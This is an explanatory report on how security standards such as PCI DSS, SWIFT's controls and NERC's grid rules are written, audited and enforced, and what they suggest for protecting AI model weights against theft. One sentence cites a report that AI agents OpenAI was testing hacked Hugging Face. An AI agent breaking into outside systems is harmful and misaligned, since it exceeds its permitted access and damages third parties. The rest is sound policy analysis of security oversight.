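# How voluntary security standards spread and get enforced, and what they suggest for protecting AI model weights

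## Security standards, audits and the theft of AI model weights

A security standard is a written set of requirements for protecting computer systems, data or physical sites, precise enough that someone can check whether an organisation meets it. Each protective measure it requires, such as two-factor login or a locked server room, is called a control. Industry bodies and government agencies often draft standards as voluntary documents. Some stay voluntary, but firms later have to follow others because a large customer insists on them, a network shuts out firms that ignore them, or a legislature writes them into law. Security standards have been used for years, with mixed results, in payment cards, electric power, defence contracting, chemicals, nuclear power, secure computers, website certificates and cloud services. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models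 of their time, are at a much earlier stage. They have to protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (NIST, 2020), usually called SP 800-53, is the US government's 492-page catalogue of controls. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, wrote it under a federal law on the security of government systems. Organisations outside government may use it voluntarily. Nobody simply passes or fails SP 800-53, because someone first has to pick the controls that apply to a given system. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, offers ready-made selections for federal agencies. NIST also keeps revising the catalogue. Release 5.2.0, issued in August 2025, concentrates on the security of software updates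 and patches (NIST, 2025).

### Who writes, who checks, who enforces, who pays

A compliance regime consists of a standard and the bodies that write its requirements, check whether firms meet them, and punish firms that do not or reward those that do. Someone also has to pay the checkers.

These jobs can be split among several organizations or done by one. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, gives the example of ISO 14001, a standard for how firms manage their environmental impact. The International Organization for Standardization writes the standard, and independent certifiers audit the firms. The firms pay the cost, which can exceed $100,000 per facility, and gain a better reputation, particularly with environmental regulators. By 2017 the standard had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries. In American health care, by contrast, a single federal department writes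 the detailed rules for protecting patients' records, audits hospitals and insurers, and imposes the penalties.

The company under examination may pay its own assessor, the outside person or firm that checks it. A strict assessor can then lose the client to a lenient one. If a regulator or customer pays instead, that pressure goes away, but they have to find the money.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared seven American regimes for RAND, a research organisation with long ties to US national security work. They found that compliance suffers when leadership, requirements, checking or enforcement is weak. Their evidence is mostly about compliance, and they could not say which kind of regime protects best because there was too little public data on how secure the regulated firms actually were.

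### Between voluntary and mandatory

Standards bodies have no power to enforce their standards. Cihon calls these standards "nominally voluntary" and describes several ways other institutions make them binding. For example, the US Department of Defense uses an international standard for systems engineering in its contracting. A project manager cites the standard in the request for proposals, copies it into the contract, and later uses it to judge whether the contractor has delivered. No law requires companies to follow the standard, but any company that wants the contract has to.

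Private customers can do the same to their suppliers, and large multinationals do. Insurers can apply gentler pressure by charging certified firms lower premiums. Certification may also help a firm defend itself in a lawsuit. A regulation can later refer to the standard by name, which makes it illegal to breach the standard.

So standards range from voluntary to mandatory, and the same standard can bind some organizations more than others. SP 800-53 can be mandatory for a federal agency, a condition of sale for a contractor and optional guidance for a start-up. How binding a standard is depends largely on whether there is a gatekeeper, meaning a party that controls something firms need, such as a payment network, a contract or a web browser, and can withhold it.

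### Kinds of requirement and kinds of check

A prescriptive requirement specifies a measure, such as building a fence around the site, while an outcome-based requirement specifies a result, such as keeping intruders away from dangerous chemicals, and lets the firm choose the method. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that stores dangerous chemicals for research. A fence around much of an open campus would be absurd. Good locks and access control on the one building would be enough, and an outcome-based rule allows the university to use them instead.

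Flexible security rules cost more to supervise than prescriptive ones. Anyone can see whether a fence exists, but judging whether a security plan is good enough takes expertise, and two competent assessors may disagree. Firms need expertise too, and small health care providers told government auditors that they struggled to complete the risk assessments their rules required. Critics of prescriptive rules complain that firms meet the listed requirements and stop thinking about security. Many regimes combine the two approaches, with fixed rules for basics such as access control and more latitude on harder problems such as disloyal staff.

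How to check whether a firm complies is a separate choice. The cheapest method is self-attestation, where the firm signs a statement that it meets the standard. American health care relied largely on this in the early years of enforcement. When the health department began auditing a sample of organisations on its own initiative, it found that non-compliance was widespread and that many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. Some may have lied, but it seems more likely that many had never checked closely.

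In a document audit, an assessor reads policies, logs and records, and may also visit the site. This is much better at catching missing policies than policies that staff ignore. An automated scan uses software to probe a network for known weaknesses, from outside the firewall or from within. Scans are cheap enough to run often, but they find only what their makers thought to look for, and they cannot detect a bribed engineer.

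In an adversary test, skilled people try to break in as a real attacker would. Security professionals call versions of this penetration testing or red-teaming. Of the four methods, it comes closest to showing whether an attacker would succeed, but the result depends heavily on the team. If five people fail to get in over two weeks, that is decent evidence that other small teams with little time would also fail, but weak evidence that an intelligence service with a year to try would fail.

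### Why firms spend too little on security

Some standards need no enforcement. As Cihon points out, a phone that can call only its own model is worth little, so manufacturers benefit from following the common standard. Pollution standards do need it, because a factory saves money by polluting while other people breathe the smoke. Each firm does better by ignoring the standard, whatever its rivals do.

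A firm that suffers a break-in loses money, secrets and customers, so it will spend to avoid those losses. Left to itself, it won't spend to prevent the harm that falls on strangers. Sceptics of regulation reply that frontier developers already have strong reasons to guard their intellectual property, and the money and talent to do it. That is true, but whether those reasons are enough depends on how much of the harm from a theft would fall on the developer. Mitch and colleagues add that a company racing its rivals may see security as a delay, and may be even less willing to invest in it if it believes the rivals are cutting corners. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* covers a different kind of lapse that also harmed outsiders, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models.

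A compliance regime tries to change the firm's arithmetic. In simplified form, a firm complies when

C < p(F + B)

where C is the cost of meeting the standard, over and above the security the firm would have bought for its own sake. The chance that someone catches the firm falling short is p, the fine is F, and B is the business it would lose if caught.

For example, suppose compliance costs $5 million, the chance of being caught is 10% and the fine is $10 million. The expected penalty is $1 million (10% of $10 million), so a firm that looks only at the money will skip the controls and pay the occasional fine. If customers worth $100 million would also leave a firm that was caught, the expected penalty rises to $11 million (10% of $110 million) and complying is cheaper. That would still be true if the regulator caught only one offender in twenty. To make complying cheaper with the fine alone,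 the regulator would have to catch more than half of all offenders, or keep catching 10% and raise the fine above $50 million.

In real regimes, p is often too low. The American rules on health records cover more than a million organisations, but between 2010 and 2023 the number of federal investigators fell by 30 per cent, at one point to just 60, while complaints and incidents rose. B can also be smaller than it looks, because a customer who cannot do without a supplier is unlikely to drop it over a failed audit.

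The inequality describes when a firm will pay to pass the check, and passing may take much less than being secure. If the check is a signed form, the cheapest way to pass is to sign it without improving security.

### What a thief gets, and the five security levels

Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, a great deal of data and techniques that are hard to develop. The result is a file of numbers called weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the file avoids that work and expense. The thief still needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but the file itself may reveal it. The thief also needs computers to run the model, and RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens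 (a token is a word or part of one).

A developer cannot revoke stolen weights as a bank can cancel a stolen card or an administrator can reset a stolen password. The thief can run the copy on their own machines, where the developer can neither monitor its use nor switch it off, and can train it further to remove refusals that the developer built in. SecurityWeek notes that a capable intruder can copy the file without altering the original, so the developer may not even know about the theft. By 2024 RAND knew of one leading model, and possibly a second, that had leaked permanently, and it cited leaks of models from Meta and the French company Mistral. However, the files are very large, running to terabytes for frontier models, which makes an unauthorised transfer easier to notice or block.

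Theft of weights is different from two other losses that news reports tend to confuse with it. One is the loss of know-how, such as a better training method. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, observe that a stolen method is useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a stolen weight file works at once. The other is distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, without needing the original weight file. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that three US security agencies accuse China-based companies of doing this to American models. RAND counts distillation among the 38 lines of attack it analyses, but securing the server room does not stop a paying customer from collecting outputs by asking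 the model many questions.

The rest of those 38 range from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and strength against one does little against another. It therefore makes small sense to call a developer "secure" without adding against whom. RAND's answer was a five-step scale, SL1 to SL5, with each security level defined by the attackers it should stop:

- SL1 should stop amateurs, roughly one person with some security training, a few days and up to $1,000.
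- SL2 should stop professionals looking for an easy target, roughly one capable hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000.
- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, which means ten or so experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an employee with far less money who already has access.
- SL4 should stop the routine operations of the leading state hacking agencies, each comparable to 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and the help of a government.
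- SL5 should stop most of the operations to which the most capable states give top priority, each comparable to 1,000 specialists with several years and up to $1 billion.

"Stop" is a little strong. RAND says that systems at the first four levels can "likely thwart" such attackers, and for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim as much. RAND does mean the word "routine" in SL4 literally, since it estimates that the top states can each mount more than 100 operations of that size every year.

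Defined this way, the levels are outcomes. RAND also listed suggested measures for each level, which makes the scheme more prescriptive, but it described the result as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. People still use it to measure security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the attacker categories unchanged in July 2026. In December, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the Financial Times reported that both companies stood at or just below SL3.

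## Payment cards: a standard enforced by contract

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS, applies to every business that stores, processes or transmits payment card data. Its 12 main requirements cover matters such as firewalls, encryption, access to card numbers and regular testing, with 79 more detailed items beneath them. Card companies wrote the standard and enforce it. No US federal law requires anyone to follow it, but a shop that wants to take cards has little choice.

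Visa and MasterCard began with separate security programmes in 2001, according to O'Reilly's *PCI DSS*, and a business that took both cards had to satisfy both. The two companies agreed on common requirements in 2004, which Visa's *Security Standards* describes as a cooperative effort. In September 2006 American Express, Discover and the Japanese company JCB joined them in founding the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain the standard. Each card brand remained in charge of its own compliance programme, according to the council's founding announcement, *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006). The council edits the standard and approves the assessors. It does not enforce the standard, as its chief technology officer explained in the council's *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018).

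### How the contracts bind a shop

A merchant has an account with a bank, known as the acquirer, which collects its card payments through the card network. The bank needs the network's permission to do this and has to show the network that it complies with PCI DSS. It also has to hold its merchants to the standard, so it makes compliance a condition of their accounts. If a merchant falls short, the network can penalise the bank, which can recover the money from the merchant through fines or higher fees. As a last resort, they can stop the merchant from taking cards.

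For most shops that would be close to shutting down. In the compliance inequality, B is nearly the whole turnover, which explains how the standard spread so widely without a law and why firms put up with the cost. At a March 2009 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010), the subcommittee's chairwoman, Yvette Clarke, put that cost at up to $18 million a year for the largest merchants.

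In practice, the heavy penalties tend to come after a theft. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, found no direct legal consequence for a merchant that fills in its compliance forms untruthfully, though the card brand may fine it if thieves later get in. A dishonest merchant's risk of a penalty therefore depends mostly on whether it is robbed, which is less likely than an inspection would be. Fining firms after a theft is tolerable when banks can cancel the stolen cards, but it is much less suitable for model weights, which can't be cancelled.

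A few states partly back the contracts with law. Rahaman and colleagues name Nevada, Minnesota and Washington as states whose laws refer to PCI DSS, but found nothing in those laws about cheating in certification.

Retailers objected to the whole arrangement. At the 2009 hearing, David Hogan of the National Retail Federation argued that card companies should stop requiring merchants to keep card data. He said it made more sense to guard the data in a few secure places than to expect millions of shops to lock it up, as Retail IT Insights' *NRF Calls PCI Standards 'Elaborate Patch'* reports. Clarke raised a related point about card technology. Britain had moved to chip-and-PIN cards, and one measure of its fraud losses fell from £219 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007, while American cards still relied on a magnetic stripe. Both complaints have merit, because the card companies write the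 rules, and making merchants protect a vulnerable card number costs the card companies less than replacing the card.

### The yearly check, for a large merchant and a small one

Card brands sort merchants by how many transactions they handle a year. The details differ between brands, but roughly, a merchant with more than 6 million must have an on-site audit, one with between 1 and 6 million may need one, and one with fewer than 1 million doesn't need one.

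A large merchant hires a firm from the council's list of Qualified Security Assessors. The assessor visits the site, checks how staff have set up the networks and databases and whether they have installed software patches, and interviews employees. Some merchants also have an interim assessment several months before the final one, so that they can find and fix controls that have lapsed. The assessor records the status of every control in a Report on Compliance, which the merchant sends to its bank.

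In addition to the audit, an Approved Scanning Vendor, also from the council's list, scans the merchant's systems over the internet every quarter and scores each weakness from 0 to 10 for severity. The merchant must fix anything that scores 4 or more, along with anything PCI DSS specifically forbids, and then order another scan. The vendor should issue a passing certificate only after that.

Small merchants are scanned too, but they fill out a questionnaire about themselves instead of being audited. There are four main types of questionnaire, for different kinds of business. Rahaman and colleagues went through the longest one for merchants, which has 340 multiple-choice questions. They found that 271 were about company policy or what the merchant's software can do, and an outsider could check none of these automatically. The other 69 were about the security of networks, systems and applications,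 and a scanner could verify 31 of them. So the bank has only the merchant's word on more than nine questions in ten. Most merchants are small enough to be checked this way, so the quality of the scans matters a great deal.

### A deliberately broken shop

To test the scans, Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop with 35 security flaws and paid scanning companies to certify it. The shop had a catalogue, customer accounts and a checkout connected to a dummy payment service. A scanner could in principle detect 29 of the flaws from outside, but not the six in how the shop stored card numbers and passwords internally. The council's rules required merchants to fix 26 of the 29 detectable flaws.

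Six scanning services took part, four of them on the council's approved list. The researchers had each service scan the shop with every flaw in place, made only the repairs it required, and had it scan again until it issued a certificate. Then they counted the remaining flaws.

| Scanning service | Price | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
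| Approved | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Approved (two services sharing one scanning system) | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Not approved | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Not approved | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six scanning services certified a shop that still had serious holes. None detected that the shop sent login details without encryption, and none found its SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker run database commands by typing them into a web form. Each scanner sent between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, but SQL injection flaws are hard to find from outside. Price was a poor guide to quality, since the most expensive service left more flaws than the cheapest approved one.

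The flaws that the scanners found but let pass are harder to excuse. Every scanner detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should mean automatic failure under the council's guidelines, but only two required the researchers to close it. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that the scanning companies have a reason to be lenient, since the merchants they check are also their customers.

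The researchers then checked 1,203 websites that took card payments. They could not attack live shops, so they wrote a scanner that ran 17 of the tests without disturbing the sites. It found at least one violation on 94% of the sites, and 86% had at least one that should have disqualified them from certification. The most common serious failing, on 760 sites, was loading code from other companies without checking whether it had been altered. Another 169 sites, or 14%, left sensitive traffic unencrypted.

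The 86% figure should be read with caution. The researchers assumed that these sites had passed a scan, because banks require it, but they didn't see the certificates. Some sites may never have had a proper scan, in which case their banks failed to notice. Much of the total also comes from flaws that would take an attacker some effort to exploit. Even so, the live sites had many of the same weaknesses that the scanners had let through in the laboratory. When shown the results, the council replied that it changes its own test sites to stop scanners gaming them and that it routinely warns or removes scanning companies after customer complaints. It also said that banks and card brands needed efficient, automatic ways to inspect the compliance reports they receive.

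### Compliance between audits

Audits at large firms are more thorough than scans, but they happen only once a year. Verizon, the telecoms company, also sells PCI assessments, and for more than a decade it has published figures on compliance between audits. It counts the firms that have every required control in place at the interim assessment, some months before the final one. Nearly all of these firms have passed a full assessment before.

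The share rose from 11.1% in 2012 to 55.4% in 2016, according to Verizon's *2019 Payment Security Report Executive Insights* (2019). Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) shows that it then fell to 27.9% in 2019, recovered to 43.4% in 2020 and declined every year after that, to 14.3% in 2023. Verizon thinks preparing for a new version of the standard contributed to the last drop.

The drop in full compliance is less drastic than it looks, because a firm fails if it lacks even one of hundreds of controls. On average, the firms assessed in 2023 lacked only 4.5% of the controls they needed, down from 7.7% in 2019. The samples also appear to be small. Verizon's percentages for individual controls suggest about 65 firms in 2023 and 35 in 2022, so a few firms either way would change the share that were fully compliant by several points. The data come from Verizon and five other assessment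 companies, and Verizon says it does not know what share of the world's assessments they cover.

The series is more useful for showing which controls firms fail to maintain. Regular security testing was the most common failure in every year from 2014 to 2023, and in 2023 fewer than half of firms had it fully in place. Firms also struggled to keep a list of the systems that handle card data, failing a quarter of the checks on it. Both tasks must be repeated all year and are easy to put off until the assessor is due. In an earlier report in the series, quoted by Digital Transactions, Verizon said that passing proves only that a firm could show compliance at that moment, for the sample of systems checked.

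### Heartland and Target

Heartland Payment Systems handled about 4.2 billion card transactions a year for more than 250,000 American businesses. At a Federal Reserve workshop, its chief executive, Robert Carr, described how thieves broke in, and Cheney (2010) recorded his account in *Heartland Payment Systems*. In late 2007, the thieves entered the company's office network through a web form whose eight-year-old code was open to SQL injection. They spent almost six months hiding there and looking for a route into the separate network that processed payments. Once inside that network, they installed software that copied card numbers as they passed through. They reportedly took up to 130 million numbers, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Heartland Security Breach*.

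Assessors had certified Heartland several times while the flawed form was online. According to Electronic Payments International, the last certificate dates from April 2008. By Carr's account, the thieves were probably already in the office network by then. Carr concluded that assessors need a scope wide enough to see how an intruder could move from a network without card data to one that has it. He also complained that assessors did not share what they learned about attacks, even though thieves had used the same method many times in the preceding months.

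Heartland announced the breach in January 2009. Visa removed it from the public list of compliant companies, fined it and put it on probation, but let it keep processing payments while it sought a new certificate. Cutting Heartland off would have hurt a quarter of a million merchants who had done nothing wrong, so the networks' strongest penalty was hard to use against a company of that size. Bank Systems & Technology reports that Heartland still lost half its market value and had spent or set aside more than $32 million by early 2010. Another processor, CardSystems, had gone out of business after a breach in 2005.

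The assessment firm Trustwave certified the retail chain Target on 20 September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing card details from it. They took the details of about 40 million cards between 27 November and 18 December, according to Target's chief financial officer, Mulligan (2014), in *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan*. The thieves used a supplier's stolen login to enter Target's systems, then put software on the tills that read each card's magnetic stripe before Target encrypted the data. MPR News' *Target missed data breach warnings* (2014) reports that Senate investigators concluded that Target had missed several warnings and that the supplier's security was weak. Target (2014) expected $148 million in breach expenses in one quarter of 2014, partly for claims by the card networks, with insurance covering $38 million.

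### Was any breached firm compliant?

The card industry's standard reply to these cases is that the certified firm had stopped complying by the time thieves got in. Visa's chief risk officer, Ellen Richey, said a "lack of ongoing vigilance" had left Heartland exposed. *Visa Security Summit opens with no sympathy for Heartland* (Dissent, 2009) notes that Visa had repeatedly said no breached company was compliant when the breach happened. Verizon said the same of all the breaches it had studied (Verizon, 2015) and later of every card breach it had investigated (Verizon, 2017).

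An investigator could in principle disprove this claim by finding all the required controls in place at a breached firm, but that finding is hard to reach. An investigator who arrives after a theft knows where the thieves got in and can search there until a missing control turns up. Requirements such as "develop and maintain secure systems" are also so broad that a successful break-in almost counts as proof of a violation. The investigator's client may also have an interest in the result. Star Tribune's *Target expects challenge from card companies over data breach* reports that Target told its shareholders an outside assessor had found it compliant that autumn. Target also told them that it expected the card networks' investigator to disagree, and that its liability depended partly on who was right.

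Even if every finding was fair, the claim is weaker evidence for the standard than it seems, because most firms are out of compliance on any given day. In 2015 Verizon found that only 29% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. Suppose compliance gave no protection and thieves struck at random. Then 71% of their victims would be non-compliant, and ten victims in a row would all be non-compliant about 3% of the time. At the 2023 compliance rate of 14.3%, that would happen about 21% of the time. A long enough run would still be evidence that compliance helps, provided investigators examined breached and unbreached firms equally hard. Verizon did report in 2017 that breached firms had done worse on 10 of the 12 requirements. That is the right sort of comparison, and it counts a little in the standard's favour, though a firm that has just lost its customers' data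 can expect a closer inspection than one preparing for its annual audit.

The reply also fits some cases badly. The flaw at Heartland was there during several assessments, so it can't have appeared through carelessness after the last one. According to documents that the House committee obtained, Hannaford, a supermarket chain, learned on 27 February 2008 that criminals were using card numbers from its network. It received its PCI certificate the next day, while the intruders were still inside. Either the assessor was wrong to certify Hannaford, or Hannaford met the standard and the thieves got in anyway. The industry's reply defends the written requirements by implying that the certificate is unreliable, but the certificate is all that a bank or a customer gets to see.

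### Substitute controls and version 4

Most PCI DSS requirements are prescriptive, but a firm that can't follow one as written for a genuine technical or business reason may use a compensating control, which is a different measure that does the same job. For instance, an old till system that can't support modern passwords might sit on an isolated network that few staff can reach. The assessor decides whether the substitute is good enough. About a quarter of the firms in Verizon's 2023 data used at least one compensating control, most often for the rules on secure software. Version 4 of the standard added a customised approach, which lets a firm meet a requirement's stated aim in its own way without having to show an obstacle. This approach relies more on the judgement of assessors, who had already missed many problems.

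Version 4 has 64 new requirements, according to Verizon Business (2023). It replaced the previous version in spring 2024, and Verizon gives 31 March 2025 as the deadline for firms to comply. One important addition covers the pages where customers type their card numbers. These pages often run scripts, small programs supplied by other companies for advertising, analytics or customer chat. A thief who alters a script can copy the card number as the customer types it, before the shop can encrypt it. In 2018 thieves did this to an airline's website, affecting 380,000 transactions. Merchants now have to keep a list of the scripts on their payment pages, authorise each one, make sure nobody has tampered with it and watch for changes.

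The rule addresses a weakness that Rahaman and colleagues had found on 760 of their 1,203 sites, but it became binding about seven years after the airline theft. At the 2009 hearing, Clarke had already complained that the card brands updated the standard only every two years and by unanimous consent, while attackers changed their methods constantly. Firms need notice before a new requirement takes effect, particularly when millions of them must change their systems, but thieves can use new methods of attack in the meantime.

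### SWIFT and the banks

SWIFT, the cooperative whose network banks use to send each other payment instructions, imposes similar requirements on banks. In February 2016, thieves broke into the systems of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and stole about $81 million by sending false instructions over SWIFT. They did not need to break into SWIFT's central network because the bank itself was poorly protected. SWIFT responded by setting mandatory controls for the banks connected to it and requiring each one to attest that it met them. It later decided that self-attestation was not enough and required an independent assessment as well. Like the card networks, and like browser makers with website certificates, SWIFT could impose these requirements without legislation because its users could not easily do without it.

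## The North American power grid: from voluntary rules to fines

Power companies in the United States and Canada also started with voluntary rules, but no company could shut out one that broke them, as a card network can. On 9 November 1965, a fault in Ontario spread across the north-eastern United States and left about 30 million people without electricity. In response, the industry founded NERC, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, in 1968 to write rules for running the high-voltage grid that the companies shared. The rules covered, for example, how much generating capacity to keep in reserve and when to warn neighbouring companies of trouble. NERC could urge a company to follow the rules but could not fine it.

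Utilities followed the voluntary rules inconsistently. Peer pressure worked well enough while most of them were local monopolies with little reason to compete. In the 1990s the federal government opened wholesale electricity to competition, and a company that kept capacity in reserve for everyone's benefit could now lose a sale to a less careful rival. A careless company also suffered only part of the damage from a failure, because blackouts spread. By the end of the decade NERC was asking Congress for legal powers to enforce the rules, because it no longer expected competitors to follow them voluntarily.

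Congress had not acted by 14 August 2003, when about 50 million people in Ontario and the north-eastern and midwestern United States lost power. Several power lines in Ohio had failed after touching overgrown trees, and the local utility's operators missed the danger because their alarm software had stopped working. American and Canadian investigators found that companies had broken NERC's rules, including the duty to warn neighbours, and recommended mandatory rules with penalties. Congress made the rules mandatory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, then designated NERC to enforce them, according to Troutman Energy Report's *NERC Reacts to Grid Cyber Security Threats* (2009).

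### Who drafts, who approves and who punishes

Under the 2005 law, NERC drafts the standards with teams from the industry, and companies vote on the text. FERC then approves each standard or sends it back. FERC can also order NERC to write or change a standard, but it doesn't write standards itself. In July 2026, it ordered new standards for data centres and other large computing loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*).

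NERC has delegated monitoring companies and enforcing the standards to regional bodies. There were seven in 2019, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2019), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. FERC can also punish companies directly, but GAO found that in practice it referred violations to NERC.

The industry drafts the standards because power engineers know things that a regulator doesn't, and a clumsy rule could cause an outage. However, the companies that help write a standard also have to pay to comply with it, which gives them a reason to keep it lenient. Mitch and colleagues expect a similar trade-off if AI developers run their own certification scheme. The requirements would be more lenient but would better fit how developers work. FERC's power to order changes to grid standards is supposed to limit the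 leniency.

### Owners decided what was critical

The first of NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, its security rules for the computers that run the grid, became enforceable in 2009. Each owner first listed its critical assets, the facilities and equipment whose loss would affect the grid's reliability, and then the computers those assets depended on, called critical cyber assets. Only these computers had to meet the security requirements.

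Owners decided for themselves what was critical. In a letter about the problem, FERC (2009) said it had noticed this "significant discretion" when it approved the standards and had told NERC to add an outside review of the owners' lists.

NERC surveyed companies about the second half of 2008, and its chief security officer, Michael Assante, reported the results in a letter to the industry, *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (2009). Only 31% of the unaffiliated companies that replied had listed a critical asset, and only 23% had listed a critical cyber asset. Assante accepted that many small companies owned nothing important enough to list. He was more concerned that 71% of companies that owned or ran power plants, and more than 37% of those that owned transmission lines, had listed no critical asset.

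Some owners had a respectable engineering reason for their short lists. Engineers design the grid to survive the sudden loss of its largest single component, so an owner could honestly conclude that losing any one of its plants would not matter much. Assante replied that this reasoning works for accidents, which seldom strike many places at once, but an intruder could attack many substations together. An intruder could also take control of equipment and misuse it, which may do more damage than switching it off. Owners seemed to have started by assuming that nothing was critical, then added items one by one. Assante suggested that they instead treat everything as critical until they could show otherwise.

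Owners also lacked information they needed to judge the threat. That July, Assante told Congress that much of the relevant information was classified and that the government had limited means of sharing it with them (*Testimony of Michael J. Assante*, 2009).

Control Global's *The electric utility industry needs to address all of their critical assets* (2009) called the April letter "a scathing indictment of the electric industry". Assante used milder wording and accused nobody of dishonesty. But owners had good reason to keep their lists short, because every computer they listed brought costs and scrutiny. An AI developer would face the same temptation if it could decide which copies of its weights a standard covered.

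### One plant under both sets of rules

NERC later replaced the owners' judgement with fixed criteria, which took effect in 2016. Every computer system that helps run the high-voltage grid now has a high, medium or low impact rating. Most are rated low and have fewer requirements to meet. At power plants, a system that can affect at least 1,500 megawatts of generation at one site is rated medium and must meet the full set of standards.

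Suppose a company owns an 1,800-megawatt plant with three 600-megawatt units, all run by one control system. Under the first rules, its engineers could argue that the grid would survive the loss of the plant, list nothing and skip the security requirements. Under the fixed criteria, the control system is rated medium regardless of the engineers' opinion. The company can still lower the rating by giving each unit its own independent control system, because each system then affects only 600 megawatts. This partly sidesteps the rule, but it also improves security, since an intruder has to break into three systems to stop the whole plant.

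| Invented company | First CIP rules | Fixed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One 1,800 MW plant, one control system | Owner decides | Medium |
| The same plant, with an independent system for each 600 MW unit | Owner decides | Low |
| Three 600 MW plants in different places, each with its own system | Owner decides | Low |
| Three 600 MW plants run from one shared control room | Owner decides | Medium for the control room |

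The company with three separate plants could lose as much generation as the company with one big plant, but it has fewer security requirements. GAO criticised the threshold for this reason. NERC had based it on the loss of one large asset in a single event, with neighbouring regions making up part of the shortfall, and FERC's staff could offer no other analysis to support it. Nobody had evaluated a coordinated attack on many smaller sites, and FERC officials told GAO that they had lacked the information to construct a credible scenario. Grid planners can move a smaller plant up to medium if they think it matters, but FERC did not track which plants they had moved.

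Owners also still apply the criteria themselves, and some make mistakes. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* summarises the lessons FERC's staff published in October 2026 from that year's audits. Auditors found affiliates and outside firms running several companies' plants from one control point. Together the plants were large enough for a medium rating, but each company had looked only at its own share and rated itself low. Some owners of new plants had started selling power before they registered with NERC or rated their systems, and one ran this way for more than a year. The fixed threshold removed much of the owners' discretion over ratings, but someone still has to check that they have counted everything.

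FERC dealt with another form of discretion in March 2026, when it approved changes to let companies use virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical hardware. NERC had proposed excusing companies from some requirements that a system could not meet. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) records concern that companies could apply this exception themselves. FERC told NERC to oversee the alternative measures companies used. By comparison, in the payment card regime, an assessor has to accept a substitute control before it counts.

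### Audits and the $10 million fine

In the 2008 survey, companies certified their own compliance. Regional bodies began auditing them in July 2009, and FERC's staff observed about eight of these audits a year. FERC did only eight audits of its own between 2016 and 2018, then planned four a year. About 1,673 American companies had to follow the CIP standards in June 2025, according to FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026). Four audits a year would cover roughly one in 400 of them, so the quality of checking depends mostly on the regional bodies.

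In January 2019 NERC fined one company $10 million for 127 violations of the CIP standards, or about $79,000 per violation. NERC did not name the company. Secrecy may keep a utility's weaknesses from attackers, but it also spares the company embarrassment. In the compliance inequality, B, the business a firm would lose if caught, is already small for a utility whose customers can't easily go elsewhere. If customers and investors never learn the company's name, B is close to zero and nearly all the deterrence has to come from the fine.

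Utilities can recover security costs by charging customers more, which should make compliance easier to afford, but they have to justify the higher bills. An official at a national laboratory told GAO that many utilities therefore prioritize the most cost-effective protections over others that might be needed to address the risks.

### What the standards left out in 2019

GAO compared the CIP standards with the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary NIST guide that groups good security practices into 23 categories. It counted how many of the practices in each category appeared in the standards. The standards covered six categories fully, two substantially (at least two-thirds of the practices), 12 partially, and three minimally.

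The standards were strongest on access control and incident planning. They were weak on risk management and did not require companies to decide how much risk they would accept. Companies had to put security terms in suppliers' contracts and check that suppliers kept to them, but they did not have to identify the riskiest suppliers or plan and test a joint response to an attack with them.

NERC disagreed with the assessment. Its own experts had found substantially more overlap, and it pointed out that auditors have to be able to check a mandatory standard and utilities across the country have to be able to carry it out. It also cited an older GAO review that found the CIP standards and NERC's guidance together covered most of the controls in an earlier edition of SP 800-53. GAO replied that the newer framework was broader.

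NERC has a point, because a voluntary guide can include advice that would make a poor legal requirement. "Decide how much risk you will accept" is sensible advice, but a company could satisfy an auditor by writing down almost any answer. But FERC admitted that it had never assessed how the framework's practices might apply to the CIP standards, so it had not established which omissions were deliberate. It agreed to GAO's recommendations and asked for public comments in June 2020. Two sets of new rules followed, one on monitoring inside networks and one on low-impact systems.

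### Monitoring inside the network

The older CIP standards focused on keeping intruders out. They required companies to watch for malicious traffic at the edge of a protected network but not between the machines inside it. An intruder who got past the edge, or a supplier with a legitimate login, might move from one machine to another unnoticed, much as the thieves at Heartland spent months in its office network.

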